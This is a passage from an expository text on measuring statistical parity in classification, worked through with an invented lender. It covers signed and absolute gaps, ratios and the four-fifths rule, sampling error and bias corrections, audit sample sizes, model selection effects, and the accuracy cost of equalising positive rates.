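The absolute value is the safer choice for a score that combines accuracy with discrimination. Suppose the lender maximised accuracy minus the *signed* gap. Accepting everyone in group B and nobody in group A would be right for only 404 of the 1,000 applicants, but the signed gap would be −1, so the score would be 0.404 + 1 = 1.404. The original rule scores 0.812 − 0.20 = 0.612. Kamiran and Calders accept a milder form of this consequence. In their analysis, a classifier is optimal if no other is at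 least as good on both accuracy and signed discrimination and better on one, so a classifier that strongly favours the deprived group can be optimal. They regard such a classifier as an option for a user who wants to reverse the discrimination and will give up more accuracy to do so. They note that with absolute values, a classifier with a gap of zero would be better than all such classifiers.

### Averaged predictions and yes/no decisions

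Zemel and colleagues' method describes each person by their resemblance to a set of "prototypes", which are artificial reference points. Each prototype has a prediction between 0 and 1, and a person's prediction is a weighted average of these. The discrimination formula averages the predictions within each group, although the accompanying text refers to the proportion of positive classifications. The accuracy formula uses the same fractional predictions, so a person with a positive label and a prediction of 0.9 counts as 0.9 of a correct answer. Edwards and Storkey adopted the idea of weighing accuracy against discrimination, but their classifier returns only 0 or 1, so results under the two definitions are not directly comparable.

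In the lending example, using probabilities instead of yes/no decisions makes little difference. If the lender predicts each applicant's repayment probability, the average prediction is 0.60 in group A and 0.41 in group B. The gap between these averages is 0.19, compared with 0.20 for the yes/no decisions.

One version can also be zero when the other is large. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.55, while half of group B scores 0.95 and half scores 0.15. The average is 0.55 in both groups, so the averaged gap is 0. But with a cut-off at 0.5, the lender accepts all of group A and half of group B, so the gap is 0.5.

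A person who scores 0.55 passes 55% of all possible cut-offs from 0 to 1. A group's average score is therefore its positive rate averaged over all cut-offs, and the difference between two groups' average scores is the average of the signed gaps between their positive rates. In the example, the signed gap is +0.5 for cut-offs between 0.15 and 0.55, −0.5 between 0.55 and 0.95, and zero elsewhere, so the positive and negative gaps cancel. For the original lender, the gap is 0.3 for cut-offs between 0.1 and 0.4, 0.2 between 0.4 and 0.9, and zero elsewhere, so the average is (0.3 × 0.3) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.19.

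Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Retiring ΔDP* that the averaged gap is never larger than the average of the absolute gaps over all cut-offs. They also prove that the averaged gap equals the yes/no gap at some cut-off, but this result requires scores to be spread continuously. For example, if everyone in group A scored 0.6 and everyone in group B scored 0.4, the averaged gap would be 0.2, but the yes/no gap would be 1 for cut-offs between the two scores and 0 for all others.

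Their experiments show how misleading the averaged gap can be. On the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute, they trained an ordinary neural network and then another with a fairness penalty:

| | Accuracy | Averaged gap | Yes/no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 85.5% | 25.9 points | 21.8 points |
| With fairness penalty | 85.0% | 1.3 points | 15.6 points |

The penalty lowered accuracy by half a point and removed 95% of the discrimination as measured by averaged predictions, but less than a third as measured by yes/no decisions. The two measures agreed more closely on newer census data, where the same kind of penalty reduced the gap in averaged predictions from 8.0 to 1.6 points and the gap in yes/no decisions from 9.1 to 2.1.

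Kamishima and colleagues explain how a model can satisfy parity in its probabilities but not in its decisions. They construct a model in which a positive outcome is equally likely in both groups, but a single yes/no feature is more informative about it in the protected group. If the common probability is 0.6, their figures give an unprotected person a probability of 0.67 or 0.56, depending on the feature. Both exceed 0.5, so the classifier accepts everyone in that group. A protected person's probability is 0.79 or 0.48, and the classifier accepts only the 38% with the higher value. The gap between the groups is therefore zero in average probability and 0.62 in acceptance rate.

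The averaged gap would be the right measure for a lender that accepted applicants by lottery, with each score as the probability of acceptance. It is also easier to use in training because it changes smoothly as an algorithm adjusts a model, whereas a yes/no decision jumps at the cut-off. For a lender with a fixed cut-off, the yes/no gap describes what happens to applicants. Han and colleagues object that cut-offs often change, for example when a college has more places one year than the next. They would replace both versions with measures that compare the groups' whole distributions of scores, such as the average absolute gap over all cut-offs. Uncertainty about the future cut-off is a good reason to check several, but the gap at the current one still matters.

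### Differences and ratios

Dividing the lower positive rate by the higher one gives another measure of disparity, which equals 1 under parity. Ratios and differences can rank the same cases differently:

| Positive rates | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 6% and 4% | 0.67 | 0.02 |

In both rows, members of the second group are two thirds as likely to be accepted as members of the first. But raising the second group's rate to match would mean accepting 200 more of every 1,000 of its applicants in the first row, and only 20 more in the second. The gap therefore reflects how many people the disparity affects, while the ratio reflects how large the disparity is relative to the groups' acceptance rates.

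Kamiran and Calders defend using the difference by analogy with statistical testing. To test whether an employer hires men and women at different rates, a statistician can divide the difference between the observed rates by its standard error. The result indicates whether chance could explain the difference, but not how severe it is, so they measure severity by the difference itself. They acknowledge that similar arguments support a ratio. In their example, an employer hires four of five men and two of five women. The wording of such a comparison matters because the women's rate is 40 percentage points lower, but 50% lower in relative terms.

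The difference becomes uninformative when favourable decisions are rare. If an employer hires 1% of men and 0.1% of women, the difference is only 0.9 percentage points, even though men are ten times as likely to be hired. The ratio has a different weakness. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, point out that it changes if one counts refusals instead of acceptances. Acceptance rates of 6% and 4% have a ratio of 0.67, but the corresponding refusal rates of 94% and 96% have a ratio of 0.98. The difference is 0.02 either way. Since neither measure determines the other, it is most useful to report both groups' positive rates.

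The US *four-fifths rule*, the best-known limit on a disparity, applies to the ratio. Under this employment guideline, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, though this does not settle a case in court. The invented lender's ratio of 0.67 would be below the threshold. With group A's rate at 60%, group B's would have to be at least 48%, so the largest permissible gap would be 0.12. If the highest rate were 6%, the largest permissible gap would be 0.012.

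Some papers nevertheless misstate the rule as a maximum gap of 0.2 between the rates. Ferrara and colleagues give this limit as an example of a threshold, although they mainly argue against fixed thresholds of any kind. The misstated limit is more lenient than the rule unless the highest rate is 100%, in which case the two are the same. It would allow the employer who hires 1% of men and 0.1% of women. The number 0.2 is correct as a limit on 1 minus the ratio, which is how a tutorial for an IBM fairness toolkit uses it, according to Watkins and colleagues. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) applies the 0.80 threshold to the ratio and defines the parity difference separately.

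### Guessing the group from the decision

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, relate the gap to the error made in guessing an applicant's group from the lender's decision alone. The guess is A after an acceptance and B after a refusal, so it is wrong for the fraction e_A of group A that the lender refuses and the fraction e_B of group B that it accepts. The average of these two error rates, (e_A + e_B)/2, is the *balanced error*, which weights the groups equally whatever their sizes.

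The identity takes three steps:

1. The signed gap is P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B).
2. Group A's positive rate is 1 − e_A, and group B's is e_B, so the signed gap is 1 − e_A − e_B.
3. Since e_A + e_B is twice the balanced error, the signed gap is 1 − 2 × balanced error.

The lender refuses 40% of group A and accepts 40% of group B. The balanced error is the average of these two rates, 0.40, so the gap in acceptance rates is 1 − 2 × 0.40 = 0.20. The two error rates need not be equal. Acceptance rates of 90% for A and 70% for B give errors of 10% and 70%, which also average 40%.

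Under parity, the balanced error is 0.5, no better than tossing a coin. If it exceeds 0.5, the signed gap is negative, and the guesser would do better to reverse every guess. Menon and Williamson warn that a measure that counts gaps in only one direction can be gamed in a similar way, because reversing all of a classifier's decisions reverses the sign of its gap. To prevent this, they evaluate both the classifier and its reversal and keep the worse result, which is equivalent to taking the absolute value of the gap.

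The identity also gives an upper limit on the gap before anyone has chosen a decision rule. If the best possible guess of applicants' group from their features has a balanced error of 0.35, no rule that uses only those features can have a gap above 0.30. For the invented lender, the best guess assigns the lowest repayment class to group B and everyone else to group A. It is wrong for 20% of A and 50% of B, which gives a balanced error of 0.35. The lender would reach the maximum gap if it refused only the lowest class, with positive rates of 80% for A and 50% for B.

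Edwards and Storkey use a bound of this kind to justify their method, which trains a second network, the *adversary*, to guess the group from the internal numbers the classifier uses to make decisions. If the best possible adversary of a given type guesses badly, every classifier of that type has a small gap. The guarantee does not extend to more complex classifiers, and an adversary that has not been trained to guess as well as it could can make the internal numbers look safer than they are.

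Menon and Williamson show that a limit on the ratio is equivalent to a limit on a weighted average of the same two errors, although no such identity holds for the ratio itself. For a minimum ratio of 0.8, where group B has the lower rate, the condition is (4/9)e_A + (5/9)e_B ≥ 4/9. The lender's weighted error is 0.40, below the required 0.44, so the lender fails the condition. The weights depend on the minimum ratio, whereas for the gap they are always equal.

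### More than two groups

With more than two groups, there are several differences in positive rates to summarise. Suppose the lender also has 200 applicants in a group C and accepts half of them, so the positive rates are 60%, 40% and 50%.

| Summary | Value in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Highest rate minus lowest rate | 20.0 |
| Average difference over all pairs of groups | 13.3 |
| Largest difference between a group and everyone else | 17.5 |
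| Largest difference between a group and the whole population | 11.7 |

All four summaries are zero exactly when parity holds, but the lender's rule would meet a limit of 15 points under only two of them. The maximum-minus-minimum summary is the strictest because no two groups can differ by more, and the rate for "everyone else" or the whole population is an average that lies between the extremes. The corresponding ratio, which Watkins and colleagues derive for several groups, is the lowest rate divided by the highest, which is again 0.67.

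Comparing one group with everyone else reduces the problem to two groups, as Kamiran and Calders suggest, but merging the others can hide differences among them. Group C's rate is only two points below the combined rate of A and B, whose own rates are 20 points apart. Maximum minus minimum also hides differences because it depends only on the extremes, so it is 20 points whether one group or five have the lowest rate.

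Dividing groups more finely can never reduce the maximum-minus-minimum gap, since a group's rate is an average of its subgroups' rates, but it can greatly increase the gap. For example, suppose a population has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. A classifier that accepts all the Black men and white women and no one else has a gap of 0 by race and by sex, but a gap of 1 across the four combinations.

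Ferrara and colleagues discuss a proposal by Kearns and others to multiply the difference between each group's positive rate and everyone else's by the group's share of the population. A group that makes up 1% of applicants and has a positive rate 60 points below everyone else's would contribute only 0.6 points. Critics object that this may leave small groups unprotected. Without this weighting, however, a very small group can determine the whole result, even if its rate is extreme only by chance.

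## Estimating the gap from a finite sample

The lender's gap of 0.20 is exact for its 1,000 applicants, because the lender knows its decision on every one of them. An auditor who sees only some of the decisions has to estimate the gap, and so does a lender that wants to know how its rule will treat future applicants. Suppose the 1,000 applicants are typical of a much larger population. An auditor draws 150 people at random from group A and 100 from group B, and finds that the lender accepted 90 from A and 40 from B. The estimated gap is again 0.20.

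The *standard error* measures how far such estimates typically fall from the truth. If a group's positive rate is p, a single decision has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent decisions has variance p(1 − p)/n. The samples from the two groups are independent, so their variances add up. With the subscript 0 for group A and 1 for group B,

standard error = √( p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ + p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ )

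For the auditor's sample, the two terms are 0.6 × 0.4/150 = 0.0016 and 0.4 × 0.6/100 = 0.0024. They add up to 0.0040, and the square root of that, 0.063, is the standard error. About 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so the 95% interval is 0.20 ± 0.12, or about 0.08 to 0.32. The auditor can be fairly confident that a gap exists, but can't tell whether it is nearer to 10 points or 30.

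Group B makes up 40% of the sample and contributes 60% of the variance. Even with unlimited records from group A, the standard error would fall only to √0.0024 = 0.049. Adding 100 people to the current sample would lower the standard error to 0.058 if they all came from A and to 0.053 if they all came from B. A sample of 240 people from A and 10 from B also totals 250, but its standard error is much larger, at 0.158, and the interval runs from −0.11 to 0.51.

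The gap can be estimated more precisely on the Adult dataset than on the German credit dataset. In a test set of 5,000 Adult records, about a third of them women, a classifier whose positive rates matched the base rates of 31.2% for men and 11.4% for women would have a gap with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. A test set of a fifth of the German credit data would contain only about 38 people aged 25 or younger. At the base rates of 57.9% for this group and 72.8% for older people, the standard error would be 8.7 points, so even a gap of 15 points would have a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 32 points.

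All of this treats the classifier as fixed. Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker (2026), in *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness*, distinguish the noise in measuring a given classifier from the noise that the classifier inherits from its training data. A lender that had trained on different records would have a different rule, with a different true gap. An auditor of the rule now in use can ignore this second kind of noise, and allowing for it would widen the interval and could hide real discrimination. But a lender that retrains its model every month needs to allow for it to judge whether its data tend to produce unequal rules. An audit result can also go out of date when the owner replaces the model. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, therefore ask the auditor to identify which of the models the owner might switch to would keep the gap the same.

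### Why the absolute gap is too large on average

Errors in the signed gap average out to zero, but taking the absolute value makes the estimate too large on average. Suppose the lender satisfied parity exactly, with positive rates near 50%. In samples of 150 and 100 people, the signed estimate would be spread around zero with a standard error of √(0.25/150 + 0.25/100) = 0.065. Estimates of +0.06 and −0.06 would be equally likely, and both would become 0.06. For a normal distribution centred on zero, the average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard error. The auditor would therefore report a gap of about 0.05 on average, even though the true gap is zero.

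The bias shrinks quickly as the true gap grows, because fewer estimates fall on the wrong side of zero. In samples of this size, a true gap of 0.05 appears as 0.066 on average, a gap of 0.10 as 0.103, and a gap of 0.20 as 0.200. The bias therefore hardly affects the original lender, but it does affect classifiers trained to satisfy parity. A classifier that accepted exactly 20% of each sex in the population would still show an average gap of about 0.01 in a test set of 5,000 Adult records, so a published gap of one percentage point on such a test set is hard to tell apart from parity.

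When an experiment is repeated on several random splits, it is better to average the signed gaps and take the absolute value at the end, because each absolute gap is too large on average and averaging them does not remove that bias. A researcher with a single sample can subtract the square of the standard error from the square of the signed estimate, which is too large by exactly that amount on average, and then take the square root. For the auditor, 0.20² − 0.063² = 0.036, and the square root is 0.19. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the corrected estimate is zero.

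### Many groups, and the trouble with the bootstrap

With many groups, the bias can be much larger. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) examined six summaries of the differences among groups, including the highest rate minus the lowest, and found that all of them overstate the true differences. In one simulation they divided 5,000 people equally into between 5 and 150 groups. The bias grew with the number of groups, because each group became smaller and its rate noisier. If 100 groups of 50 people all have a true rate of 80%, the highest and lowest observed rates will typically be more than 25 points apart.

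This can mislead anyone who compares protected attributes. In an example from Lum and colleagues, a model classifies text whose authors fall into 15 age groups and write in 40 languages. If people are spread evenly over the groups, the model will appear to treat languages more unequally than ages, even if the true differences are the same.

Lum and colleagues recommend the variance of the groups' rates as a summary, because its bias has a simple formula. On average, the observed variance equals the true variance plus the average squared standard error of the groups' rates. Subtracting an estimate of the second term removes the bias. With two groups, the corrected variance is half the corrected squared gap described above.

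Analysts often use the *bootstrap* to put an interval around the result. They draw new random samples from their records, with replacement, recalculate the summary for each, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. But the observed rates already differ from the true rates by chance, and redrawing adds a second round of chance differences, so the variance of a redrawn rate is about twice that of the original one. Subtracting one round of noise leaves the other, so Lum and colleagues subtract both in what they call the double-corrected estimator. They tested the three versions on 100 simulated groups, 1,000 times for each scenario. The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true variance.

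| Scenario | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal true rates, 50 people per group | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal true rates, 10 to 90 people per group | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| True rates from 10% to 90%, 50 people per group | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| True rates from 10% to 90%, 10 to 90 people per group | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

Bootstrapping the absolute gap between two groups has a similar flaw. Every recalculated gap is zero or more, and very few are exactly zero, so the interval almost never reaches zero even if parity holds. Bootstrapping the signed gap avoids this.

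The correction changed one of the conclusions on the Adult data. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier with 87.3% accuracy and compared five racial groups and eight age groups. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in the true positive rate, the share of people with incomes above $50,000 whom the classifier identifies, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. The two sets of intervals differed most for this rate, which is calculated only from the high earners in each group and therefore uses fewer records than the positive rate.

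### A test that adapts to the size of the group

A fixed limit on the gap is the same for an estimate from 10 people as for one from 10,000. Ferrara and colleagues propose replacing it with a statistical test, with different methods for small and large groups. For large groups they use the *Wald test*, which divides the estimated signed gap by its standard error. In the auditor's sample the result is 0.20/0.063 = 3.2. Under parity, chance would produce a value beyond ±1.96 5% of the time, so the test rejects parity at the 5% level.

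In small groups, the Wald test can greatly underestimate the uncertainty, because the auditor has to calculate the standard error from the observed rates. If a group has two members and the classifier refused both, its observed positive rate p is zero, and so is the term p(1 − p)/n, even though two people are too few to establish the rate with certainty. The bootstrap fails in the same way, since every new sample drawn from two refusals contains only refusals.

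For these cases, Ferrara and colleagues count the accepted and refused people inside and outside the group, which gives four cells. They use a *Dirichlet distribution* to describe the uncertainty about the cells' shares, which must add up to 1. They start from a distribution in which every combination of shares is equally likely, which amounts to adding one imaginary person to each cell, and update it with the actual counts. They then draw many sets of shares from the updated distribution, calculate the gap for each, and report the range of the middle 95%. When both people in the two-person group are refused, its estimated positive rate averages 1/4 instead of zero. The next table gives intervals from the Adult data, where a negative gap means that the group's rate is lower than everyone else's.

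| Group | People | Wald interval | Dirichlet interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18, race "other" | 2 | −0.204 to −0.192 | −0.190 to 0.488 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −0.271 to 0.041 | −0.176 to 0.176 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −0.182 to −0.123 | −0.174 to −0.115 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −0.130 to −0.097 | −0.127 to −0.097 |

The procedure uses the Wald test if all four cells contain at least 30 people, and the Dirichlet model otherwise. The auditor's sample has cells of 90, 60, 40 and 60, so it qualifies for the Wald test. The exact switching point matters little. Over 20 random splits of the Adult data, the number of violations fell from 1,159 with a switch at 1 person per cell to 1,098 with a switch at 10, and then stayed within two of 1,098 for every switching point up to 1,000.

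Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence of disadvantage. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a classifier refuses 90% of the population, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, before the test can find it disadvantaged. As a rough check, if the group's true refusal rate were also 90%, the chance of 35 refusals in a row would be 0.9³⁵ = 0.025, the probability a two-sided 5% test allows in each direction. If the classifier refuses half of the population, a group of ten is large enough, but at least nine of its members must be refused.

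The test has two weaknesses as a definition of unfairness. With enough records, any gap other than zero becomes a violation. If each group had 100,000 people and a positive rate near 50%, the test would reject parity for a difference of half a percentage point. In small groups, failing to reject parity is weak evidence that it holds, as the 15-point gap in the German example illustrates. Reporting the interval guards against both mistakes because it shows which gaps are compatible with the data. An auditor who tests many groups should also expect false alarms, on average two in 40 independent tests at the 5% level when parity holds.

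### How many people an audit needs

An auditor can choose the sample size in advance so that the test is likely to detect a gap of a given size. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give the formula. For an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level, the total number of people is

n = ( 2.8 × (σ₀ + σ₁) / (gap − tolerated gap) )²

where σ₀ and σ₁ are the groups' values of √(p(1 − p)), and 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the chance of detection. The formula assumes that the auditor divides the sample between the groups in proportion to σ₀ and σ₁. Unless one group's rate is near 0% or 100% and the other's is not, this means taking roughly equal numbers from each.

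Singh and colleagues apply the formula to a model that predicts incomes from US census data, with positive rates of 44.0% for white people and 34.8% for Black people. Detecting this gap of 0.093 takes about 855 people. Black people make up only 7% of the dataset, so an auditor who sampled at random without regard to race would need about 3,400 people by the same calculation, some 220 of them Black. A parity audit is also relatively easy because it needs no labels. Detecting the difference of 0.11 in the same model's true positive rates takes 1,379 people, and the auditor must also know their actual incomes.

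The required sample size grows with the inverse square of the gap. With rates near 50%, about 200 people are enough to detect a gap of 0.20, but a gap of 0.05 takes about 3,100 and a gap of 0.02 nearly 20,000. If some gap is tolerated, the sample size depends on the difference between the actual gap and the limit. The invented lender's gap of 0.20 is easy to distinguish from zero, but showing that it exceeds a limit of 0.15 would take about 3,000 people.

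These figures assume that the auditor must prove a violation. Singh and colleagues suggest this for external audits, and note that a firm checking its own model might instead prefer to require proof that the gap is within the limit. The choice matters most when data are scarce, because an auditor who must prove a violation will then usually fail, and so will a firm that must prove compliance.

### When a gap warrants action

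Statistical significance alone does not determine how to respond to a gap. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, propose four possible responses: correct the model, collect more data, monitor, or do nothing for now. Their rule for choosing among them is based on the observed gap, the probability that the true gap exceeds a threshold of practical importance, the width of the interval, and the number of relevant cases in the smaller group.

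In the lending example, the same observed gap can lead to different responses depending on sample size. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and all gaps were equally plausible beforehand. With groups of 150 and 100 people, an observed gap of 0.20 gives a probability of about 99% that the true gap is above the threshold. With 15 and 10 people at the same rates, the probability is still 77%, but the interval runs from −0.19 to 0.59, so collecting more data is the sensible response.

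In simulations, a rule based only on the size of the observed gap raised a false alarm in 37% of the cases that required no action and missed 16% of those that required it. Fan and Wang's rule reduced these rates to 4% and 5%. They also applied it to 38 audits of benchmark data. Based on the gap alone, 32 of the audits required correcting the model, but under their rule only 8 did. Of the other 24 of those 32, 20 required more data and 4 required monitoring.

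The experiments concern differences in true positive rates, so the figures may not apply to statistical parity. The benchmark audits cannot show that the new recommendations were better, because nobody knows which of the 38 models needed correcting. When serious gaps were very rare, a version of the rule with calibrated thresholds became too cautious, and its average loss was 54.5% above that of the best possible rule. Waiting for more data can also do harm, since people continue to receive the model's decisions in the meantime.

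A pass-or-fail verdict can change with small computational details when the gap is close to a legal or contractual limit. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares audits of identical models run under different numerical settings, such as the precision of the computer's arithmetic. Of the 60 verdicts, 17 had a 95% interval that contained the limit of 0.05. Six of those changed with the settings, and none of the other 43 did. The verdicts share many records, so they are not independent, but an auditor would do well to call a result unsettled when the interval contains the limit.

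### Choosing the smallest of many gaps

Researchers often train many models and keep the one with the smallest gap on the validation data. That gap usually underestimates the model's true gap. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 0.20, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.063. The smallest of the 100 estimates is on average about 0.04, which is 2.5 standard deviations below the true gap, so the chosen model looks close to parity even though it is no better than the other 99.

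In practice, researchers evaluate all the models on the same validation records, so the errors in their estimated gaps are largely shared. If the sample contains unusually strong applicants from group B, every model's gap looks smaller, which does not affect the choice of model. Only the part of the error that differs between models affects that choice. If that part has a standard deviation of 0.02, the smallest estimate averages 0.15, which is still five percentage points too low.

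Searching is worthwhile if the models' true gaps differ. Suppose they vary around 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the part of the error that affects the choice has the same standard deviation. On average, the chosen model will then have a gap of about 0.13 on the validation data and a true gap of about 0.165, so half of the apparent improvement is real.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, measured how much of the reduction in the gap carries over to new data. They trained 10,000 variants of each of several models by changing the random seed or resampling the training data. They then repeatedly drew 100 variants, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of records, and compared its gap on a separate test set with the average gap of the 100. On Adult, the chosen model's gap was smaller than the average by 0.6 points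 (random forest) to 4.5 points (decision tree), and all the reductions were statistically significant. On the German credit data, the changes ranged from a reduction of 1.4 points to an increase of 0.2, and none was significant. The chosen model had the smallest test-set gap of the 100 between 0.4% and 1.8% of the time, compared with 1% for a random choice. Laufer and colleagues attribute the weaker results on the German data to its smaller sample and to the small gaps its models had to begin with.

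Reusing the training data to estimate the gap makes the problem worse. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that neural networks trained to reduce unfairness on the COMPAS data were less fair on new records than on their training records, especially when the training set was small. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) warn that firms could exploit this difference if regulators allowed them to report fairness on their training data.

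One defence is to require a safety margin when choosing a model. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) describes a method that selects a candidate model on one set of records and releases it only if it passes a strict test on another. With a maximum gap of 0.035 and a 1% risk of error, no candidate passed unless the first step multiplied its allowance for uncertainty by more than 1.5. A candidate passed every time when the factor was 2. Candidates also passed at 2.25, but their predictions were no better than chance, so too large a margin favours useless models that satisfy parity.

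A related difficulty is knowing when to stop searching for a model with a smaller gap. Under US discrimination law, a firm can be liable if it fails to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that serves its business equally well, but the law does not specify how many alternatives the firm must try. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, derive a stopping rule. After 100 models, the chance that the next one will have a smaller measured gap is at most 7.4%, with 95% confidence. The improvement can't be larger than the smallest gap so far. If that gap is 0.15, one more model can be expected to reduce it by at most 0.074 × 0.15, or 1.1 percentage points. The firm stops when the expected reduction is no longer worth the cost of training another model.

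The bound is conservative. In experiments with credit, employment and mortgage data, the gain from each new model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than ten. With finite data, the guarantee for the true gap also requires an assumption about how the measurement error changes as the search continues. The guarantee limits only the gain from further searching, so the firm still needs separate test data to measure the chosen model's actual gap.

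### How the weight multiplies the noise

A score that subtracts t times the gap from accuracy also subtracts t times the error in the gap. If the errors in accuracy and in the gap are independent,

standard error of the score = √( (standard error of accuracy)² + t² × (standard error of the gap)² )

In the auditor's sample of 250, the standard errors are 0.025 for accuracy and 0.063 for the gap. The two errors are nearly independent, with a correlation of 0.08, so the standard error of the score is about 0.04 at t = 0.5, 0.07 at t = 1 and 0.13 at t = 2. The gap is noisier than accuracy even before it is multiplied by t, because accuracy is an average over the whole sample, while the gap is the difference between two averages over smaller groups.

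The upward bias of the absolute gap is also multiplied by t in the score, which puts useful classifiers at a disadvantage against constant rules, whose measured gap is zero in every sample. A classifier for the Adult data that is 85% accurate and accepts exactly 20% of each sex in the population would have a true score of 0.85. In a sample of 250 records, however, its measured gap would average about 0.04. At t = 3, this would lower its average score by about 0.13, to 0.72, which is below the constant rule's 0.75.

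Comparing two classifiers on the same people removes much of the noise. Suppose they disagree about 10% of the people in each group, with equally many changes from refusal to acceptance and from acceptance to refusal. The standard error of the difference between their gaps is then √(0.10/150 + 0.10/100) = 0.041. With a separate sample of 250 people for each classifier, the standard error would be 0.089. The weight t still multiplies the remaining noise. When the gap is the main source of error, a comparison at t = 2 therefore needs about four times as many people as one at t = 1 for the same precision.

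The bootstrap can show how this uncertainty affects the choice of a model. *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (2026) proposes resampling the training and validation data together and refitting the models each time. Each refitted model gives a pair of values for accuracy and fairness, and the spread of these pairs also reflects noise from the training data. An analyst can calculate the score for every pair and see how often one method beats another at a given t.

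## What equal positive rates cost in accuracy

The lender's original rule already makes the decision that is more likely to be correct for each applicant. To narrow the 20-point gap in approval rates, the lender has to reverse some of those decisions, and the accuracy it loses depends on which ones it reverses.

The two possible decisions about an applicant are right with probabilities p and 1 − p, where p is the probability of repayment, so switching from the better one to the worse loses |2p − 1| of a correct decision on average. That is 0.8 for an applicant at 0.9, but only 0.2 for one at 0.4. If there are N applicants in all, accuracy falls by |2p − 1|/N. If the applicant's group has n members, the same switch moves that group's positive rate, and with it the gap, by 1/n. Dividing the loss by the reduction in the gap gives a price:

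price = (|2p − 1|/N) ÷ (1/n) = s × |2p − 1|

Here s = n/N is the group's share of the population, and the loss is in points of accuracy per point of gap closed. Reversing a decision loses little accuracy when the two outcomes are almost equally likely. The loss per point is also smaller in a small group, where each decision changes the positive rate more.

The lender can accept more people from group B or refuse more from group A:

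| Change | People available | Possible reduction in the gap | Price per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept B's applicants at 0.4 | 40 | 10 points | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 |
| Refuse A's applicants at 0.7 | 120 | 20 points | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |
| Accept B's applicants at 0.1 | 200 | 50 points | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 |
| Refuse A's applicants at 0.9 | 240 | 40 points | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 |

A lender that wants to keep as much accuracy as possible starts with the change that loses the least accuracy per point of gap closed, which is accepting B's applicants at 0.4. Accepting all 40 halves the gap to 0.10 and lowers accuracy by 10 × 0.08 = 0.8 points, from 0.812 to 0.804. The next smallest loss per point comes from refusing A's applicants at 0.7. Refusing 60 of the 120 closes the remaining 10 points and lowers accuracy by 10 × 0.24 = 2.4 points, to 0.780.

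| Gap | Positive rate, group A | Positive rate, group B | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 60% | 40% | 0.812 |
| 0.15 | 60% | 45% | 0.808 |
| 0.10 | 60% | 50% | 0.804 |
| 0.05 | 55% | 50% | 0.792 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.780 |

This is the lender's *trade-off curve*, or Pareto frontier, which shows the highest accuracy attainable at each size of gap. Parity lowers accuracy by 3.2 points in total, and three quarters of that reduction comes from closing the second half of the gap. Limiting the gap to 0.20 or more doesn't lower accuracy, because the original rule already meets that limit.

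Each further point cut from the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the point before it, because the lender first makes the changes that lose the least accuracy. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) prove this for the gap and several related measures in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*. Menon and Williamson had proved a similar result and warned that it does not carry over to the ratio of the positive rates. The lender's ratio is 0.83 when its gap is 0.10. Raising the ratio halfway from there to 1 lowers accuracy by 1.31 points, and raising it the rest of the way lowers accuracy by only another 1.09.

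### Why the best rules use a different cut-off for each group

The lender doesn't have to list every possible change. It can name the highest price it will pay for a point of gap, λ, and make every change that costs less. In group A, it then refuses anyone for whom s_A × (2p − 1) is below λ. In group B, it accepts anyone for whom s_B × (1 − 2p) is below λ. Solving for p gives two cut-offs:

cut-off for A = 1/2 + λ/(2s_A)

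cut-off for B = 1/2 − λ/(2s_B)

At λ = 0.2, for example, the lender accepts people in A above 0.667 and people in B above 0.25. That is the rule with a gap of 0.10 and an accuracy of 0.804. (λ does the same work as the weight t in a score.)

No other rule with so small a gap is more accurate. To see why, take the signed gap, A's positive rate minus B's, and consider the total

accuracy − λ × signed gap.

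Each applicant adds to this total separately, and under the two cut-offs each applicant gets the decision that adds more, so no rule has a higher total. Another rule with a gap no larger than this one therefore can't be more accurate, because its total would then be higher.

Menon and Williamson derived constant cut-offs of this kind for rules that may use the protected attribute. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, then showed how to calculate the cut-offs from a chosen limit on the gap. Their proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistical testing, which identifies the test most likely to detect a real effect while keeping false alarms below a fixed rate. The lender's problem has the same form, since the lender wants the most accurate rule that keeps the gap within the chosen limit.

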